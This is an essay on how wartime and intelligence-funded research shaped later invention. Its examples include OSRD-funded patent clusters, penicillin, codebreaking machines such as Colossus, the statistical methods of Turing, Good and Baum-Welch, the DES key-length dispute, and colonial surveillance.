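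Bush and his colleagues decided to pay universities and companies to do the research, a radical step at the time. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) put OSRD's total spending at more than $536 million. Contractors in ten states received about 90 percent of it. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, almost twice the share at the Cold War peak.

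OSRD's leaders chose projects that could soon help win the war. For example, they put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because they considered rockets weapons for a later war. Their choices differed greatly from peacetime research. Radar made up 6.6 percent of the patents OSRD funded, but only 0.2 percent of American patents from 1933 to 1940.

To measure how this funding affected later invention, Gross and Sampat (*America, Jump-Started*, 2023) collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and linked the resulting patents to the full American patent record. They grouped the country's patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. For each cluster, they calculated the OSRD rate, the share of its patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that OSRD had funded.

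In their main equation, the logarithm of a cluster's patents in a given year is the sum of a constant for that cluster, a constant for that year, and a coefficient times the logarithm of the cluster's OSRD rate. The cluster constant accounts for permanent differences, such as Boston always having more inventors than a farming county, and the year constant accounts for national booms and slumps. The coefficient can differ every year and measures how far heavily funded clusters had moved ahead of lightly funded ones since 1930.

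Until 1940, patenting grew at about the same pace in clusters that would receive heavy OSRD funding and in those that would receive none. Patenting in the heavily funded clusters surged during the war, fell back when it ended, and then pulled steadily ahead. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD money.

Gross and Sampat say that among clusters with an OSRD rate above zero, doubling the rate was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. Both figures are probably a little high, because Gross and Sampat seem to treat the coefficient as the percentage effect of a doubling. If the coefficient is 0.3, doubling the rate multiplies patents by 2 to the power of 0.3, a rise of 23 percent.

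Jobs followed a similar pattern. In 1980, counties with OSRD patents in a given electrical industry had roughly 90 percent more workers in that industry than counties without them, though there are no prewar employment figures for comparison.

The gains came entirely from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, and mainly from electrical and electronic technology. OSRD's money helped places that were already inventive pull further ahead, and it did little for the rest. Patenting fell after the war in clusters that had received only a little OSRD funding, so part of the gap may be research that moved from one county to another. Gross and Sampat state that their comparison of clusters measures how far places diverged, not how much invention the country gained.

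### Radar in Middlesex County

The most dramatic case is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, which includes Cambridge. The Boston area was not a center of electronics before the war. OSRD then set up two large laboratories in Cambridge. MIT's Radiation Laboratory developed radar and employed more than 4,000 people at its peak, and Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory worked on ways to defeat enemy radar. OSRD funded 216 communications patents in the county between 1941 and 1948, or 45.5 percent of the county's patents in that field.

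Communications patenting in Middlesex rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, then dropped to about its prewar level. It rose again in the 1950s, and by 1965 it was more than ten times the prewar figure. Many of the researchers who had come for the radar work stayed, and the new companies around Boston became known as the Route 128 cluster, after a local highway.

The drop after 1945 makes the case more convincing, because it would not have happened if the laboratories had carried on under another name. The later growth looks more like firms, suppliers and students slowly gathering around a pool of skilled people.

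Wartime research money did not settle where the American electronics industry would end up. Massachusetts kept its wartime head start for decades, but Silicon Valley later overtook it. Although the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had funded some work in Silicon Valley's county, Gross and Sampat think postwar events contributed more to the region's growth. Central New Jersey received a lot of OSRD money and grew through 1970, yet it never became another Silicon Valley.

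### Did the Cold War do it?

An alternative explanation is that the government kept funding research heavily after the war. During the Cold War, the Pentagon often funded work in the same places and on the same subjects. In the clusters that OSRD had supported, government-funded patents grew about as fast as private ones, and military agencies paid for nearly all of the government-funded growth.

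Gross and Sampat tested whether postwar government funding explained OSRD's effect. They first added each cluster's postwar share of government-funded patents to their equation, and the results did not change. They then split the clusters by that share and found that OSRD's effect was similar in the high-share and low-share groups.

They also ruled out two simpler explanations for the growth. Later patents that cited OSRD patents accounted for almost none of it, and OSRD's own contractors for only a little. Other organizations did most of the patenting, both newcomers and established firms that moved research in from different fields or counties. The largest patent owner's share of each cluster shrank, so that "what used to be company towns became significantly more diverse". Clusters without a leading university nearby also grew, but only about half as much as those with one.

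These tests make continued research funding an unlikely main cause. Gross and Sampat also checked whether wartime equipment orders could explain their results and concluded that they could not. Cold War orders are harder to rule out, because a company that developed a component with its own money and sold it to the Air Force would count as private in this data, and the military was still a major buyer of American semiconductors in 1960.

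### Would electronics have boomed anyway?

Electronics was one of the major growth industries of the twentieth century, and OSRD's officials may have funded a field that would have grown anyway. The equal growth rates before 1940 are evidence against this but don't rule it out, because a boom could have started after 1940 without OSRD's money.

If electronics was bound to take off in the 1950s, it should have done so in other countries too. Gross and Sampat compared patenting in the United States with patenting in Britain and France, before 1940 and after 1945, in technologies that OSRD had funded to different degrees. This comparison accounts for both a general American boom and a worldwide boom in any one technology. In the quarter of technologies that OSRD had funded most heavily, American patenting rose over 50 percent more than British and French patenting. Gross and Sampat also compared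 American and foreign inventors who patented in the United States, and found a difference of nearly 80 percent.

The war complicates the comparison. Britain had a large radar program of its own, which should make the measured American advantage too small, but the war may have set back French and British electronics more than other industries, which would make it too large. Even so, the comparison strongly supports the weak form of the first-use claim as it applies to the direction of research. American inventors worked on different things after the war than they otherwise would have, and the change lasted at least a generation.

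### Penicillin and wartime medicine

OSRD's medical branch, the Committee on Medical Research, spent about $21 million on some 570 contracts to work on problems such as malaria, burns and the effects of high-altitude flight. That was roughly the cost of four hours of American military operations. The committee's wartime record was mixed, but Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, found that it had a large effect on later research.

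They sorted 5.5 million scientific papers from 1930 to 1970 by subject and compared subjects that had a committee contract to subjects that did not. They looked separately at established subjects, which had more prewar papers than the median, and at less developed ones.

Established subjects were already growing before the war, grew faster during it, and then fell back to their 1940 level by 1970. In the 1940s, though, researchers combined them with other subjects 20 to 30 percent more often than before, for instance by trying new drugs on old diseases. Less developed subjects also grew quickly during the war, and through at least 1970 researchers were still publishing 50 to 100 percent more papers a year on them than before the war. Basic research in these subjects rose at least as much as clinical research, even though the committee had been looking for practical results.

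Penicillin is the best example of a new subject. Scientists knew before the war that it killed bacteria, but nobody could make enough to treat a single patient. The committee persuaded companies to join the effort, passed information between them and a government laboratory, and organized clinical trials. The War Production Board then helped about 20 firms expand production. By 1944 they could supply the military, and in 1945 civilians could get penicillin too. Scientists had published almost nothing on penicillin before the war, but the number of papers peaked at about 450 a year in wartime and then settled at around 150.

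One of those firms was Pfizer, which in the 1930s was a chemical manufacturer best known for citric acid. It had little experience with drugs, but it made citric acid by fermentation, and penicillin is made by fermenting a mold. Pfizer became the army's biggest supplier of penicillin. After the war it used its new skills to look for other antibiotics, hired biologists and chemists, and turned itself into a drug company.

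At the beginning of the war, the committee had instead expected chemists to learn to synthesize penicillin, and it put considerable research money into that project. The project failed during the war, but some historians think what it taught chemists was still useful when they did synthesize penicillins in the 1950s.

The effect on drugs extended beyond antibiotics. In the 1950s, types of drug the committee had worked on yielded one or two more new products a year than other types. At the peak, companies that had taken part in the wartime program were 25 percentage points more likely than other drug companies to introduce a new drug in a given year.

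The wartime surge in malaria research, by contrast, did not last. Japan had cut off the supply of quinine, so researchers identified and synthesized more than 14,000 compounds in search of a substitute. The number of papers on antimalarial drugs rose sharply and then fell after the war, probably because malaria was a serious problem for American soldiers in the Pacific but a minor one for American civilians. Still, cancer researchers later borrowed the program's methods for screening compounds.

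Together with the patent study, this suggests that wartime money has its most lasting effects on young subjects in places that already have many researchers. Researchers in a mature field tend to return to its existing problems, journals and careers after a war, but in a field that barely exists, the war's problems may be the only ones anybody has worked on.

### Research money and first use are different things

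Both studies compare fields that received wartime money with fields that did not, so neither compares one first use with another. OSRD funded radar, explosives, cryptography and medicine at the same time, and a cluster counts as equally affected whether its engineers worked on aiming guns or protecting messages. Testing whether it matters if a technology is first used for fighting or for intelligence would require comparing similar technologies with similar funding but different first uses.

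Army doctors faced many urgent medical problems in the First World War too, but the American government had no program of directed medical research. Gross and Sampat looked at the subjects on contemporary lists of those problems and found little sign that the war had increased research on them. Both wars gave scientists a reason to work on medical problems, but only the war with funding and coordination had a lasting effect. This supports the idea that wars can shape later invention through research money. It also suggests that a peacetime program of the same size and urgency might have done much the same, in which case wartime use was not essential.

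After the war, the Public Health Service took over the medical committee's forty-odd open contracts, which became the core of the grant program at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), now the main American funder of medical research. NIH copied the wartime system of having outside scientists judge proposals, but not the practice of telling scientists what to work on. When Gross and Sampat controlled for the subjects NIH later funded, their estimates barely changed.

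### What happened when the Pentagon pulled back

The patent study ends in 1970. From the end of the war until then, the Pentagon was one of the largest funders of university research in the United States, and the most important one in the physical sciences and engineering. The study therefore doesn't show how the wartime clusters would have fared if the military had largely stopped funding academic science.

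In the 1970s, the Pentagon cut its university funding under political pressure. The cuts reached nearly two-thirds by the middle of the decade, and the Pentagon never fully restored the money. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that the cuts led to fewer university scientists, fewer PhDs and less research. Young scientists who had Pentagon money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave academia. Many went to industry, where some of them patented more. But overall the cuts appear to have reduced the number of inventions that drew on science in the affected technologies, and the American lead in fields the Pentagon had supported shrank.

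The military eventually lost out as well. Fewer PhDs went to work for defense companies. In the most affected technologies, defense patents with links to science increased at first, perhaps because scientists had moved to industry, and then declined for a long time.

This can be reconciled with the finding that the wartime clusters sustained themselves, because that finding concerns commercial invention and this one concerns academic research. Commercial invention around Boston could continue with private customers and money. University physics and engineering had few sources of support as large as the Pentagon, and they had grown for 25 years on the assumption that it would keep paying. A cut after such a long period may also do more damage than ending a five-year program would. Most likely, a short burst of money can start a line of invention, but the academic research behind it, and the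 national lead that comes with it, need continued support.

The Pentagon also had its own goals for the research it funded. Glantz and Albers (1974), in *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, argued that the department planned its research programs intelligently to meet the military needs it foresaw. Its officials wanted to rebuild ties with universities. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, an article in an activist magazine, quotes the Pentagon research director George Gamota on the department's strained relations with scientists. "We are now working to repair those relationships," he told a symposium in 1980.

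### Wars that left little behind

The American Civil War also drew inventors into military technology, but only temporarily. Khan (2015), in *The Impact of War on Resource Allocation*, found that the war made people less mobile, reduced inventors' financial returns, and gave people with better uses for their time a reason to switch to weapons. Khan calls this a significant misallocation, but a period of rapid catching up followed the war.

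During both the Civil War and the First World War, American patents for artificial limbs rose to about 2.6 times the level expected from patents in other medical and mechanical fields (Clemens and Rogers, 2023, *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*). About 35,000 Union soldiers survived the Civil War with amputations, and the First World War left around 300,000 veterans with amputations worldwide.

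How governments bought artificial limbs affected what inventors worked on. In the Civil War, the Union let soldiers choose their limbs but paid a fixed price of $75 for a leg and $50 for an arm. One leading manufacturer said a leg cost him $150 to make. The average share of limb patents that stressed low cost, simplicity or easy adjustment more than doubled from 16 percent, and more patents stressed comfort. By the First World War, military doctors chose most of the limbs, and they wanted veterans back at work. Inventors focused less on comfort and designed more attachments for jobs such as welding and woodworking.

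Wartime buyers changed the direction of invention within a few years, but neither boom in artificial limbs lasted. After the First World War, European governments built up their own limb industries and stopped relying on American makers. Many veterans also disliked the products. When the government offered Union veterans cash in place of a replacement limb, the overwhelming majority took it.

How long wartime spending influences later invention probably depends more on the number of peacetime uses for what people learned in the war than on whether the government paid for research or for finished goods. Radar engineers had skills that many civilian industries wanted, whereas limb makers had one product, which its users often preferred to go without. Purchases can also have lasting effects. The machine tools that the Air Force bought stayed standard for roughly two decades.

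Wars can also reduce invention for a long time by killing people who would have become inventors. *Human-Capital Shocks and Innovation* (Repetto, Cipullo and colleagues, 2026) matches British military deaths in the First World War to patents from 1895 to 1979, parish by parish. A 10 percent increase in a parish's deaths lowered its chance of producing any patent by about 0.1 percentage points. The effect on breakthrough patents was three times as large.

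Fewer new inventors appeared in the parishes that lost more men, and established inventors there became less productive, especially in complex fields at the frontier of technology. Inventors depend on the people around them, so when a place loses some inventors, the rest produce less, which is the Middlesex mechanism in reverse. Repetto and colleagues found that moving, collaborating and having a stronger local community of inventors made up for only part of the loss.

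## Intelligence first: codebreaking, secrecy and what reached civilian life

Intelligence agencies usually hide a new codebreaking machine that works, because an enemy who finds out about it will change ciphers. In Arthur's model, early orders push a market toward one technology only if later buyers can learn from them or share parts and software, so machines that an agency keeps completely secret don't affect what civilians choose.

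Intelligence use should therefore affect a technology's dominant design less than military use does. Its influence has to spread through people who leave secret work, or through methods they publish without explaining where they learned them. It can also last through the agencies, which keep buying machines and guarding secrets in peacetime.

### Colossus and ENIAC

Two electronic machines from the Second World War allow a fairly direct comparison. Britain built Colossus to break German codes. The US Army ordered ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, to calculate artillery tables, which tell gunners how to aim.

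German commanders sent some of their most important messages by teleprinter, using a cipher machine called the Lorenz. Each character traveled as five on-or-off signals, which twelve rotating wheels scrambled. To read a message, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park needed the starting position of every wheel, and there were far too many combinations to try. The mathematician Bill Tutte found a flaw that let them work on two wheels at a time. They compared the changes from one character to the next in the scrambled message with the changes the two wheels would have produced. The changes matched about half the time at a wrong starting position and slightly more often at the right one.

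The two wheels had 1,271 starting positions between them. The telephone engineer Tommy Flowers and his team at the British Post Office finished Colossus at the end of 1943. It read the message from a loop of paper tape at up to 5,000 characters a second. It counted the matches, moved a wheel on by one position and started again, printing the positions that scored unusually high. A message of 5,000 characters took about a second per pass, so trying every position took a little over 21 minutes.

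Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, conclude that Colossus was neither programmable nor a computer, though it is often called the first programmable electronic computer. The machine could count and apply logical tests but could not multiply. Its users could change the tests, but not the order in which it performed operations. Flowers, its designer, wrote in *Design of Colossus* (1983) that at the time he had "no thought or knowledge of computers in the modern sense".

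ENIAC did arithmetic, and its users could make it carry out almost any series of calculations, but they had to rewire it and reset its switches for each new problem. In *Twenty Years of Bitext* (2013), a talk given with his colleague Brown, the former IBM researcher Robert Mercer recalled that the machine weighed about thirty tons, held two hundred decimal digits and could do 350 multiplications a second.

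The team's plans for a successor, EDVAC, removed that difficulty. In April 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann circulated a draft design in which the machine kept its instructions in the same memory as its data, so users could change the program without rewiring the machine. Haigh and Priestley describe later computers as modeled on this design. It spread easily because it was not secret. ENIAC appeared on the front page of The New York Times in 1946, the army showed it to visitors, and that summer the University of Pennsylvania, where its builders worked, taught a course on the new machines.

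After the war, workers took most of the Colossus machines apart, and the people who had built and run them kept quiet for three decades. Many computer pioneers first heard of Colossus in 1976, when the computer scientist Brian Randell described it at a history conference in Los Alamos.

The electronic machine that did the most in the war therefore contributed little to the design of later computers. The influential design came from the ENIAC project, which finished too late for the war. The army did not formally accept ENIAC until July 1946, and von Neumann soon had it working on the hydrogen bomb. Power companies likewise ignored the type of reactor that made plutonium at Hanford. The strong form of the first-use claim fails again for the dominant design, but the weak form does better because the army's wartime money brought together the people who designed EDVAC.

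The philosopher Jack Copeland thinks secrecy changed a great deal, and has argued that if Britain had put the Colossus machines at the center of a research laboratory, the internet and the personal computer might have arrived a decade or more earlier. That seems unlikely, because Colossus could not multiply. According to Haigh and Priestley, the passion of its designer, Tommy Flowers, was electronic telephone exchanges, not computers, and he thought of Colossus as part of that work.

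### What the codebreakers took home

People who left Bletchley Park could use what they had learned there, provided they did not say where it came from. Britain had three important computer projects just after the war, and Bletchley veterans led two of them. Alan Turing designed the Automatic Computing Engine at the National Physical Laboratory, and Max Newman, who had run the section that used Colossus, set up a computing laboratory in Manchester. Maurice Wilkes, who had attended the Pennsylvania course, led the third project at Cambridge. All three led to commercial machines.

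Newman and Turing knew that thousands of electronic valves could work together reliably, which many engineers doubted. This knowledge probably gave them the confidence to begin. The basic design of a computer that stores its program in memory owed more to the American draft and Turing's own prewar theory than to Colossus.

Some of Bletchley Park's effects on mathematics had little to do with codes. *The Legacy of Bletchley Park on UK Mathematics* (Shiu, 2024) traces many postwar careers to friendships made there. Peter Hilton, who arrived at 18, became a leading topologist because his drinking companion Henry Whitehead invited him to Oxford as a research student. When Hilton objected that he knew nothing about topology, Whitehead told him not to worry. Tutte, who had trained as a chemist, won a fellowship at Cambridge through his wartime success. He thought the fellowship's prestige allowed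 him to keep working on graph theory, which his supervisor, another codebreaker, advised him to drop.

These cases resemble that of the radar researchers who stayed around Boston. But they are evidence about the effects of concentrating talent, and a wartime weapons laboratory might have produced equally useful friendships.

### Turing's arithmetic of evidence

Codebreaking did have one method of its own that proved useful elsewhere, a way of adding up weak evidence. Turing explained it to newcomers in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015 edition), a wartime paper that stayed secret until 2012, using an example unrelated to ciphers. Suppose one man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four men who die from other causes. The problem is to find how likely it is that a man who died in bed died of heart failure.

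Before taking into account that the death happened in bed, the odds of heart failure are 1 to 4. A death in bed is 8/3 times as likely if the cause was heart failure than if it was something else (2/3 divided by 1/4). Multiplying the odds by 8/3 gives 2 to 3, or a probability of 40 percent. This method is Bayes' theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century.

A codebreaker might have to multiply hundreds of such factors for each possible setting of a machine. Turing replaced the multiplication with addition by taking logarithms. He measured evidence in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor, so the bed counts for about 4.3 decibans. One starting position out of 1,271 begins at odds of 1,270 to 1 against. About 31 decibans of evidence bring it to even odds, and another 20 bring it to 100 to 1 in favor.

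Turing used this scoring against the German navy's Enigma machine, which sailors set up by choosing three wheels from eight and putting them in order, giving 336 possible arrangements. A Bombe, the electromechanical device that tested Enigma settings, took about 20 minutes per arrangement, so one Bombe needed about 112 hours to try them all. On a good day Turing's method identified the right-hand wheel from the messages alone, which left 42 arrangements and cut the time to about 14 hours.

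I. J. Good, a young mathematician who became Turing's assistant in 1941, spent much of his later career publishing these ideas without the codebreaking. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) matches his papers to the wartime problems behind them. One of the best known deals with estimating the frequency of rare events. Enigma operators picked three-letter groups from a book, and Turing wanted to know how often each group would turn up, although most of the 17,576 possible groups had appeared rarely or never in the messages he had.

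Turing's estimate used the number of groups seen once, twice, three times and so on. If *n*<sub>r</sub> is the number of different groups seen exactly *r* times in a sample of *N*, his estimate of how often such a group will appear is (*r* + 1)/*N* multiplied by *n*<sub>r+1</sub>/*n*<sub>r</sub>. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 400 groups seen once and 100 seen twice. A simple count would give each group seen once a probability of 1 in 1,000. Turing's formula gives 2/1,000 times 100/400, or 1 in 2,000. The remaining probability is assigned to groups that have not appeared yet.

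Good published the formula in 1953 and credited Turing, but did not mention his own employer, Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ. He did not reveal the formula's use against Enigma until 2000, 13 years after Slava Katz of IBM applied it to word sequences that were rare in or missing from the text used to train a speech recognizer.

Secrecy slowed Good and made him less persuasive. When his book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* came out in 1950, British statisticians mostly rejected Bayesian reasoning, and he could not tell them that it had helped break German naval codes. One reviewer wrote that statisticians in general would not accept his approach. His obituary in The Times nevertheless called him one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, and Shiu agrees that his campaign for Bayesian reasoning succeeded.

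It is hard to say how different statistics would be without Bletchley Park. The American statistician Leonard Savage argued for similar ideas in 1954 after different wartime work. Abraham Wald and George Barnard each independently invented Turing's technique of weighing evidence as it arrives and stopping once there is enough. Good had trained in pure mathematics and the war pushed him in a new direction, but others were already close to several of the methods he brought out.

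### Learning from what is hidden

In 1963, Lloyd Welch was working at an Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) research center in Princeton that did secret mathematics for American codebreakers. There he found a way to fit what are now called hidden Markov models. His colleague Leonard Baum formalized the method mathematically, and it became the Baum-Welch algorithm.

A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves between states nobody can see and produces something visible at each step. For example, a person behind a screen might have a fair coin and a biased one that lands heads 90 percent of the time. He is equally likely to start with either coin, and after each toss he has a 20 percent chance of switching to the other. He calls out the results but never says which coin he used.

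Suppose he calls out two heads. There are four possible explanations:

| Coins used | Probability of using these coins and getting two heads |
|---|---|
| Fair, fair | 10.0% |
| Fair, biased | 4.5% |
| Biased, fair | 4.5% |
| Biased, biased | 32.4% |

Together they make 51.4 percent, the probability of two heads under the model. Now suppose the 20 percent figure was only a guess. Of the 14.5 points in which he started with the fair coin, 4.5 involve a switch, so the better estimate of his chance of switching away from it is 4.5/14.5, or 31 percent. The same calculation for the biased coin lowers the estimate to 12 percent. With these two estimates, the probability of two heads rises to 53.9 percent, so the model fits what he called out slightly better.

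The algorithm repeats that step on long sequences. It uses the current guesses to estimate how often each hidden event happened, treats those estimates as actual counts, and revises every number in the model. It can also revise each coin's chance of landing heads. A hundred tosses have about 10<sup>30</sup> possible explanations, but Welch's calculation reuses work across them, so each pass along the sequence takes only a few hundred steps.

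Jack Ferguson, who joined the center in 1962, gave a first-hand account in *A conversation with John (jack) Ferguson about Lloyd Welch* (2023). The Russian engineer Ruslan Stratonovich had already shown how to infer the hidden states when the model's parameters were known. Welch, who had not seen that work, added a way to learn the parameters from data by revising them repeatedly. He had only an informal argument that each revision should improve the model. Baum spent years seeking a proof and put the problem to visiting mathematicians each summer. One of them, Jack Eagon, eventually proved that each revision makes the observed data more likely or leaves their probability unchanged. The method can still settle on a mediocre model if the first guesses are bad.

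The method could plausibly be used for codebreaking, since a cipher machine has hidden settings and visible output, though Ferguson does not describe this use. The method also finds patterns in ordinary text. When two IDA mathematicians, Robert Cave and Lee Neuwirth, applied it to English letters with two hidden states, it separated the vowels from the consonants without being given either category.

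Welch's method and Turing's came out of the same small profession, but there is no good evidence of a closer link. Both use probability to work back from a message to its hidden cause, and Good was a consultant at IDA from 1962 to 1964, when Welch was doing this work. However, Ferguson credits Welch and mentions Good only in connection with a different algorithm.

### How it reached speech recognition

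Hidden Markov models suit speech. The hidden states are the sounds a speaker means to make, and the visible output is what a microphone picks up. But someone outside the secret world first had to learn the method, and government censors had to clear every paper from the Princeton center. Baum got several papers cleared from 1966 onward. Ferguson says that Baum and Welch never published an unclassified paper together, and hints that there were secret ones.

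James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the method to speech in the early 1970s. The Pentagon's research agency paid for his thesis project. The system in Baker's *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975) got about 83 percent of words right, but only 49 percent of whole utterances.

Accounts differ on how Baker learned the method and how it reached IBM. Rabiner, in *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model*, says that Baker learned it from Baum's papers and introduced it to IBM when he and his wife Janet went to work there. Janet Baker wrote in Speech Technology magazine that her husband had learned the techniques at IDA and that IBM's group developed them independently at about the same time. Her account of IBM is probably more reliable, because she worked in the group and had no obvious reason to deny her husband credit.

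IBM's researchers had reached a similar approach from information theory. Brown and Mercer, who worked there, recall that the group jokingly called Bayes' theorem the fundamental equation of speech recognition. The recognizer estimates how well a phrase fits the sound and how common the phrase is in English, then multiplies the two. If "wreck a nice beach" fits the sound twice as well as "recognize speech" but is fifty times rarer, "recognize speech" is 25 times as likely.

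The group needed huge amounts of machine-readable text to measure how common phrases were, and such text was scarce in the 1970s. They tried children's books and Voice of America scripts before settling on 1.5 million words of laser patents. Later they got about 100 million words of legal depositions that IBM had typed up to defend itself in an antitrust case. In the late 1980s they applied the same approach to the Canadian parliament's bilingual records to translate French. This work did not depend on intelligence agencies, and it did as much as Baum-Welch to move language technology toward statistics.

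In 1980 the Princeton center itself got special permission to invite selected outsiders to lectures by Ferguson and his colleagues. Three researchers from Bell Laboratories attended and taught the method to colleagues there, including Lawrence Rabiner, whose 1989 tutorial made it easy for others to use. Hidden Markov models were the preferred technology by the early 1990s, and AT&T put automated operators on its telephone network in 1992. The Bakers' company, Dragon Systems, began selling continuous dictation software in 1997.

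The method took almost thirty years to get from Welch's work to the telephone network. Secrecy was part of the reason, but computers in 1970 were also too slow to do much with it. Neural networks have since replaced hidden Markov models in most speech recognizers. The practice of learning from large amounts of data has lasted, although IBM had its own reasons for adopting it.

Intelligence work probably sped up speech research without much changing its direction. Without the Princeton center, speech recognition would probably have arrived at much the same learning method some years later. The best clue is that three statisticians, Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin, published a more general version of the method in 1977. Some of their work built on Baum's, which he felt they had slighted, but all the ideas the method needed were public by then.

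### The agencies as customers

Codebreaking agencies were also among the first organizations to buy computers. By 1947 both the army's and the navy's codebreakers had decided to get them, according to an internal history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which took over American signals intelligence in 1952. During the war they had built electronic machines that each attacked a single foreign cipher system, because urgent work on the next cipher always kept them from building anything more general.

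The navy's advocate for computers, James Pendergrass, had taken the 1946 course in Pennsylvania, so the codebreakers got their idea of a general-purpose computer from the artillery project. In 1950 Engineering Research Associates, a company founded by former navy codebreakers, delivered a general-purpose computer to the navy, then offered a version to commercial customers. Its co-founder William Norris and engineer Seymour Cray later moved to Control Data, which led the world in fast scientific computers during the 1960s. IBM also built the NSA a huge machine called HARVEST, which ran from 1962 to 1976.

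Snyder (1977), in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry*, complained that published histories left all this out because the agencies had to stay anonymous. Samuel Snyder had been Pendergrass's counterpart in the army, so he was defending his own record, and the same anonymity makes his case hard to check. The agencies probably sped up the building of very large, fast computers, but they had less influence on the basic design, which they had borrowed. They were also never the only big customer, since weapons laboratories wanted fast machines too.

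### The fight over 56 bits

Until the 1970s governments had a near-monopoly on serious cryptography, the making of codes. Outsiders published little about it, and few companies needed it. Then banks and government offices began to send sensitive data between computers. The National Bureau of Standards, which set technical standards for the American government, asked for a single cipher that everyone could use for unclassified data. IBM submitted one, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it.

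The argument was about the length of the key, the secret number used to encrypt and decrypt a message. An attacker with no better method can try every key, and each extra bit, or binary digit, doubles the work. An earlier IBM cipher had used 128-bit keys, but the proposed standard used 56-bit keys, which allows about 72 quadrillion of them.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University thought a 56-bit key was too short. They estimated in 1977 that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every 56-bit key in 20 hours and would cost about $20 million to build. They suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher that only it could break. According to an internal NSA history released decades later, the agency had pressed for 48 bits while IBM wanted 64, and they compromised on 56. The machine that Diffie and Hellman described would have needed less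 than five minutes to try every 48-bit key and about seven months to try every 64-bit one.

The bureau invited outside experts to discuss the cipher in September 1976. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977) recorded the experts' objections in *Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* and tried to answer the main ones. The bureau adopted the cipher as the Data Encryption Standard the next year without changing its key length.

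Senate investigators then examined whether the NSA had interfered improperly. They published an unclassified summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, in 1978. They found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, but had not tampered with the design. They also asked Congress to clarify what role the government should have in public cryptology.

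The NSA's influence was mixed. In about 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack on ciphers of this type, and the standard resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack twenty years earlier. They had strengthened the cipher against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept it secret. Besides helping to keep the key short, the agency had helped keep a valuable technique out of universities.

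The standard lasted a little over two decades. In 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. The government chose a replacement through an open international competition. Two Belgians designed the winning cipher, which has keys of at least 128 bits.

### How the near-monopoly broke

By then academics had made a more important advance. Older ciphers required two people to share a secret key before they could communicate. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman showed how strangers could agree on a key over an open line. The next year Ronald Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT published a cipher with two keys, one that locks a message and can be made public, and another that unlocks it. Its security depends on large prime numbers being easy to multiply but very hard to recover from their product.

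GCHQ had found both ideas several years earlier and kept them secret until 1997. Clifford Cocks, who worked out the two-key cipher there in 1973, drew, according to Shiu, on a university seminar about factoring. His former supervisor, Bryan Birch, had given the seminar, and a Bletchley veteran had taught Birch. One line of influence therefore ran from wartime codebreaking through a university to GCHQ. It did not extend to the version that now protects online payments, because the people who developed that version knew nothing about GCHQ's work.

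American officials tried to slow the public researchers down. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, wanted to patent, but it withdrew the order after protests. Some researchers later agreed to show the NSA their papers before publishing them, though they were not required to. Export rules were more effective. Into the 1990s, companies often had to weaken the encryption in products they sold abroad, and the government kept most of those limits until 2000.

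Reactors had needed enriched uranium, which the government controlled, but cryptographers needed only a university job and a blackboard. By the late 1970s they also had commercial customers, and probably no agency could have kept the field to itself for much longer. Intelligence use clearly affected control and rules in this case, but the effects lasted only while outsiders had little reason to do the work themselves.

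The NSA has kept some influence through its expertise. In 2006 the bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographers soon noticed that the generator's designer could have built in a way to predict the numbers. NIST withdrew its support only after documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden in 2013 revived the suspicion.

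### Did surveillance come home from the Philippines?

Intelligence work has affected most people's lives indirectly, through codes and computers. The historian Alfred McCoy argued for a more direct link in *Policing America's Empire* (2009), claiming that methods the United States developed to control the Philippines helped to create its system of surveillance at home.

American troops fought Filipino independence forces from 1899 to 1902, and resistance continued in places for years. The army knew little about the country, so it gathered information on a large scale. Officers filled in cards on influential Filipinos, noting their appearance, property, relatives and loyalties. The colonial police combined telegraphs, photographs and numbered files with networks of informers. They also collected scandal they could use to pressure politicians. By McCoy's account, Manila's police eventually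 had cards on about 70 percent of the city's people. Colonial officials could go further than police in the United States because Filipinos had fewer legal protections.

The main link to the United States was Ralph Van Deman, an officer who had run the army's intelligence files in Manila. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, he persuaded the army to set up a proper intelligence staff and became its head. His organization watched German Americans, socialists and labor unions, with help from hundreds of thousands of civilian volunteers. Other veterans of the Philippines worked for him.

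Van Deman's career shows that colonial experience reached Washington, but not that surveillance would have been much different without it. American police were already filing criminals' photographs and body measurements before 1898. Chicago police had spied on anarchists in the 1880s, and private detectives had infiltrated unions for decades. Van Deman also took advice from British intelligence officers in 1917. Britain had built a domestic security service without drawing on experience in the Philippines, and the United States, entering a world war with millions of recent immigrants, would probably have wanted one anyway.

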